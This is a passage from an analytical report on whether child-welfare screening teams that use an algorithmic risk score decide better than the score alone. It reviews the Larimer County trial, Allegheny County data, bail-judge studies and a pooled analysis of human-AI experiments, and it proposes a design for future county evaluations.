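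If a test leaves out the automatic rule acting alone, a failure can look like a success. Suppose staff alone decide 70 of 100 reports correctly, the rule alone 80, and staff with the score 76. The score helps the staff, but they still do worse than the rule alone. Complementarity means that people and an algorithm together decide better than either would alone, which here would require more than 80 correct decisions.

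When every decision is a yes or a no and both kinds of error count equally, the condition for beating the rule is simple. If the rule is right on a share a of reports, staff override it on a share o, and a share q of those overrides are right, then

combined accuracy = a + o(2q − 1).

Staff improve on the rule only if more than half of their overrides are right, because each right override adds a correct decision and each wrong one removes one. For example, a rule is right on 80 of 100 reports, and staff override it on 20. The number of correct decisions rises to 88 if 14 of the overrides are right, but falls to 76 if only 8 are.

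An agency can seldom do this calculation directly, because it sees what happened to a family after the decision it made but not what would have happened after the other one. A randomized trial can compare staff who have a score with staff who don't, but if the law forbids using the automatic rule, researchers have to estimate how it would perform.

### The Larimer County trial

The best evidence comes from the trial that Grimon and Mills ran in Larimer County between November 2020 and March 2022. The first time a household was reported, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups, and screening teams could see children's scores in only one of them. The assignment followed the mother, so a family stayed in its group if someone reported the children again. The February 2026 version of the paper analyzes 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they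 recorded it in their notes for at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the model's developers controlled. They counted six kinds of hospital visit, starting 30 days after the report, then put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

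| Outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Emergency visits that better care could have avoided | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
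| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The change of 0.05 standard deviations is an average across every child in the group. Children who entered foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than those who did not, so the change is about a ninth of that gap. Much of it came from the worst cases. The share of children in the top 1 percent of the harm index fell by 60 percent, or about 20 children.

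All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six drops is statistically significant at the 5 percent level by itself. The drop in injuries, the result most likely to be quoted, has a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a 43 percent drop to a 2 percent rise. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. They tried several other methods of combining the outcomes, which gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

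A software error also overwrote the random assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped, and an attempt to fix it moved another 80 from the group without scores to the group with scores. Under the least favorable assumption about those 80, the effect on the harm index shrinks to 0.041 and the p-value rises to 0.10.

Other checks are more encouraging. For about one child in nine in the score group, the system failed to show the score when the team tried to look it up. Those children did no better than children in the other group. Hospital visits for less urgent problems did not fall, so families were probably not simply avoiding hospitals. The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

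On balance, the score probably protected some children, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even a small benefit would cover the tool's cost, which was about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills use $62,500 as a low estimate of what one maltreated child costs the government, so preventing five cases would pay for the tool. Many of the children may already have been maltreated before the trial. If preventing further harm saved only a quarter of the $62,500 per child, the tool would need to protect 18 children.

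Grimon and Mills did not build the model, but the developers' center supplied the scores and the list of which families were in each group. Two developers of such tools also lead the wider research program that includes the trial.

### How screening improved without more visits to high scorers

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children in both groups, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. The score could still protect children because teams that saw it chose different families at each level of the score.

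The evidence for this depends on the randomization, which put similar children in both groups. The agency did not investigate children whose reports it closed, so if those children came to less harm in the score group, the teams there must have sent investigators to more of the children in danger. Harm among children with closed reports was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group, though this result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

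Investigators' findings are consistent with this. They found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited in the group without scores and about 11 percent in the group with scores. Investigators were not given the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries in that group. Among children scoring 16 to 20, those whom teams picked for a visit had been to the hospital more often for such harm in the previous six months, although the teams could not see medical records.

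A high score alone is a poor reason for a visit because it estimates a child's risk of harm, not how much a visit would reduce it. Suppose one child has a 40 percent chance of serious harm, and a visit would lower that to only 38 percent because the agency recently investigated the family and already has a worker there. Another child has a 15 percent chance, which a visit would lower to 5 percent. Visiting the second child prevents five times as much harm. Of the Larimer County children with a score of 20, the agency had investigated 30 percent in the year before the report.

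Nearly all the benefit came from difficult reports. In about half of cases, the teams' notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations among the children in those cases and did not fall among the others. The benefit was also concentrated in reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. Children in difficult cases came to more harm to begin with, so there was more to prevent. But the pattern also fits the suggestion in the notes that a quick summary of the past left teams more time to think about the new allegation.

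The trial provides only limited evidence that the score reduced racial disparities. Without the score, Black children in the lower half of the risk scale were 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, the gap fell by 13 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but none of these changes is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported them as jointly significant, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how a statistics command had handled their data.

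### What the score would have done alone

State law ruled out a group in which the score decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what the score would have decided. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the scores the teams could not see, and assumed a rule that would investigate the top 30 percent. Each child falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the team investigated and whether the rule would have. The teams investigated at nearly the same rate whatever the score, so they and the rule would have agreed on an investigation only about as often as by chance. The approximate numbers in the table are based on that rate of agreement.

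| Teams without the score | Automatic rule | Children per 1,000 | Harm used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 90 | What actually happened |
| Close | Close | 490 | What actually happened |
| Investigate | Close | 210 | What actually happened, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Close | Investigate | 210 | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit of a visit |

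For a child in the last row, the estimate is

harm under the rule = max(y − R, L),

where y is the child's actual harm index, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and L is the lowest value the index can take, for a child with no harmful hospital visits. Nobody knows R, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values.

The third row heavily favors the rule because it removes investigations from 210 families on the assumption that no child is worse off. The rule therefore cannot look worse than the teams without a score. Even so, teams with the score had lower average harm than the rule for any value of R below one standard deviation, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. At higher values of R, average harm was about equal.

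That result is suggestive, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that teams with the score do better on child harm than the score alone. It shows that they did at least roughly as well as the rule did under the assumptions most favorable to it. A more balanced assumption would be that losing a visit causes as much harm as gaining one prevents. The rule's gains and losses would then largely cancel out, unless it was particularly good at choosing children whom a visit would help, which it was never trained to do.

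The advantage of teams with the score over the rule is clearer in who gets investigated. This comparison needs no guess about R, because the ranking shows which children the rule would have picked. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without a score did. Teams with the score came closer than the rule to equal investigation rates across race, ethnicity, sex and income, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

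Equal rates are not necessarily the right ones. Low-income children in the trial came to more harm than others when teams had no score, which could justify investigating them more. Grimon and Mills respond that the rule's additional visits would not have reduced harm among these groups more than the teams with the score did. That response again depends on the guess about R, so it is less certain than the investigation rates.

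The estimate also applies only to a rule based on this model's score. Grimon and Mills tried a hypothetical rule that always picks the children who will later come to the most harm. It did better than the teams if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, so a better algorithm could in principle outperform them. The trial did not test a current language model that reads the whole file, so a county cannot use its results to predict how such a model would do.

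### Weaker effects in another county

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large, unnamed western county. The county's tool went live in December 2021. For technical reasons, screening teams that met in the morning had access to the score, but those that met in the afternoon did not. Vaithianathan led the development of the Larimer tool and others like it, so this is not an outside evaluation.

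The effects were small. In the fullest version of the analysis, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate children in the low and medium risk categories, and about 2 points less likely in the lowest and highest categories. They also sent more low-risk families to a less formal assessment. The effects faded over time, even though staff consulted the score more often.

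Readers have good reason to be careful with these numbers. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But the paper's discussion of its limitations says that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The study could therefore only compare mornings with afternoons after the launch, when the two sessions handled somewhat different reports. The raw difference is also in the opposite direction. Teams that used the score investigated 46 percent of children, compared with 39 percent for teams that did not use it.

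This study also could not have detected what happened in Larimer County. It measured investigation rates by risk category, which hardly moved in Larimer either, and had no hospital records, so its small effects are weak evidence against a benefit to children. The fading is more concerning. Larimer's trial lasted 17 months, and children who joined in the last quarter showed no benefit, though there was little time left to observe them.

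Haim and Vaithianathan also report that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. This is unsurprising, because the model is built to predict removals and staff are not trying to. They acknowledge that the tool's data don't include the current allegation, so the score has no legal basis for deciding a case, but they still suggest that counties consider a presumption in favor of investigating high-scoring reports. Larimer's results give little support for such a presumption, since teams there improved without one.

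A trial in another agency adds little evidence about harm to children. According to Grimon and Mills, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) tested whether a similar tool changed caseworkers' decisions and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial. It also randomized teams by day, so a family could switch groups each time someone reported it again. If each new report has an even chance of being scored, a family that starts without a score and is reported twice more has a one in four chance of never being scored. This mixing makes it harder to detect any effect on what later happens to the children.

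Two studies of tools that agencies use after a report has been screened in also found mixed results. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Eiermann's 2024 study of 121 counties showed no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in poor families may have increased. Parker and colleagues (2022) compared counties within one state and found that investigations of poorer families rose in some while disparities fell in others. Investigators have already met the family when they use these tools, so neither study's results apply closely to screening.

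### Allegheny County with and without its staff

Allegheny County has data on all three arrangements, though from different years and without randomization. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analyzed the first version of the tool independently of the county. They considered a hypothetical rule that would automatically trigger an investigation of every child on a report with a score of 15 or more.

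| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Automatic rule | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The combination has the smallest gap, but it is only slightly smaller than the gap before the tool. It narrowed because the investigation rate rose more for white children (almost 12 percentage points) than for Black children (9 points), and many families would not welcome an increase for both groups. In Larimer County, the gap narrowed mainly because teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. A county that reports only the gap would not show which of these changes had happened.

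The size of the automatic rule's gap depends on its threshold. A threshold of 15 gives nearly the largest gap of any that Cheng and colleagues tried, and it would have selected about 62 percent of children overall for investigation, compared with the staff's 58 percent. That helps explain why the gap is larger than the 15 points that Fogliato and colleagues estimated for a rule that selected as many reports as staff did. At every threshold from 10 up, though, staff with the tool had a smaller gap than the rule.

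Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, which were removals and repeat reports. The 13 staff they observed and interviewed weighed the whole report and corrected for what they thought the tool got wrong, rather than trying to predict those two outcomes. So whether the staff made the tool's decisions better or worse depends on the outcome used to judge them.

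Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to count something closer to mistakes. They called a decision a false negative if staff closed a report and the child entered foster care within six months. After the county adopted the tool, these cases fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports about white children, and from 30.2 to 27.0 per 1,000 reports about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 217 to 178 per 1,000 for white children and from 248 to 202 for Black children. Such investigations became more common among the abuse reports that the county must always investigate, so a general decline doesn't explain the drop.

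These figures suggest that both kinds of error became rarer. They are weaker evidence than a trial would give because they compare different years. False negatives have no comparison group, since the county never closes the abuse reports. The measure also relies on removals, the event the tool predicts, and an agency that investigates more high-scoring families will close fewer reports that end in removal. The racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half, but that estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The overall gap in screening rebounded in later years, while the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

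The two authors who built the tool also disclose interests in a company that sells data analysis. This is a reason to want someone with no stake in the tool to evaluate hospital outcomes, but not to dismiss the findings, especially since Cheng and colleagues independently found a slightly smaller gap with the tool than before it.

### Judges and other people who did worse

Research on bail decisions is less favorable to human judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that about 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. According to Cheng and colleagues, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges given a score made decisions that were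 more racially unequal than both their earlier decisions and the score's recommendations.

Algorithmic advice can also make little difference. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which one judge received a pretrial risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. Overall, the assessment changed little about the judge's decisions or what defendants did afterward. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a method similar to the Larimer estimate to compare the judge alone, the assessment alone and the judge with the assessment. The assessment did not make the judge more accurate, and on its own it generally did worse than the judge.

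People did worse than the algorithm in one setting and better in another, and in neither did combining the two clearly produce the best result. Differences between bail and screening may explain why the results differed. A judge usually decides alone and quickly, and the assessment predicts roughly what the judge is supposed to be worried about, such as whether the defendant will miss court. A screening team in Colorado also has the allegation to consider. No study has tested this explanation by moving the same people or the same tool from one setting to the other.

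*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

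The European Commission's newer hiring and lending experiment fits this pattern, because most of the professionals in it would have earned more by always following the system.

This finding implies that as models improve at a task with one agreed measure of success, people become less likely to add anything, and a review step that once helped may start to make decisions worse. An agency therefore cannot test human review once and rely on the result for ten years. This concern applies less to a decision like screening, where the legal standard differs from what the model predicts, but it applies fully to any part of the job that is only prediction.

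### When people and a score are likely to help each other

To make better decisions with an algorithm, staff need relevant information that it lacks, and they need to know what that information is. The Larimer trial and the pooled experiments both support this. Larimer's teams had the allegation, and supervisors interviewed at the end of the trial correctly recalled that the score summarized only history. Bail judges who override a score because of a defendant's manner in court may believe they have extra information when they have none.

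The score must also supply something the staff would otherwise miss. A summary of nine years of reports helps a team that has ten minutes, but it would do less for a specialist with a whole day to read the file. Similarly, the Larimer benefit disappeared in the simple cases, where the team presumably needed no help.

Staff then have to override the score in the right cases. An agency can test this with the formula at the start of this section, but only if it follows up on overrides. If fewer than half of them turn out to be right, the agency should look for the cases where they go wrong before it considers an automatic rule. An average can hide a type of report or a group of staff for which overrides work well, as it would hide the best tenth of the bail judges.

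Grimon and Mills suspect that deciding in groups and keeping the tool simple also helped. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial could not test them because every team decided as a group and used the same tool.

### A minimal evaluation

A county that has a score, or is about to buy one, could run the following evaluation. It mostly repeats the Larimer design but fixes that design's known faults.

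1. **Fix the outcome in advance.** The county chooses one measure of harm from hospital records and publishes exactly how it will calculate it. It lists separately the groups of children it will compare.
2. **Randomize households and keep them in their group.** Before the start, someone tests the software on families that have split up or merged and on children with no mother on file, the kinds of families that caused trouble in Larimer County.
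3. **Run the automatic rule silently.** For every report, the software stores the decision that a fixed threshold would have produced, and nobody acts on it. The evaluator then fills in the four cells twice, first assuming that a lost visit does no harm and then that it does as much harm as a gained visit prevents.
4. **Enroll enough children.** Judging by the uncertainty in the Larimer results, a trial would need about 11,500 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 21 percent fall in injuries at the usual 5 percent level. Larimer would have needed three and a half years to reach that number, so several counties should pool their cases.
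5. **Look for fading.** The evaluator reports the effect for each half-year, with the same length of follow-up for every child. If it shrinks or the developers replace the model, the county randomizes again.
6. **Give the assignments to an outsider.** An evaluator with no financial interest in the tool holds the list of groups, and the contract lets her publish whatever she finds.

Withholding a score that may protect children needs justification. This is easy to give at the start, because nobody knows whether the score helps and the families without it get the same screening as before. It becomes harder once there is good evidence of a benefit. A county that repeats the trial at that point could give every team a score and compare the old model with the new one.

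A small county that cannot join a larger trial could use a measure that needs fewer children, the share of investigated children whom investigators find injured. In Larimer County, this measure showed a clear difference with only 1,065 children. The investigators must not know which families had a score. A team could raise the share just by investigating fewer families, so the county should also count injuries among closed reports where it can.

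The county could also run a real third group, in which the score decides alone, on a decision that the law leaves open. For example, it might have a second supervisor reread 20 closed reports each week. In a randomly chosen third of the weeks, the score alone would pick the reports. In another third, a supervisor would pick them without the score, and in the rest she would pick them with it. The county would then count how many of the reread reports should have been investigated. Nobody would lose a visit because of this test, and after a year the county would know which method finds the most mistakes.
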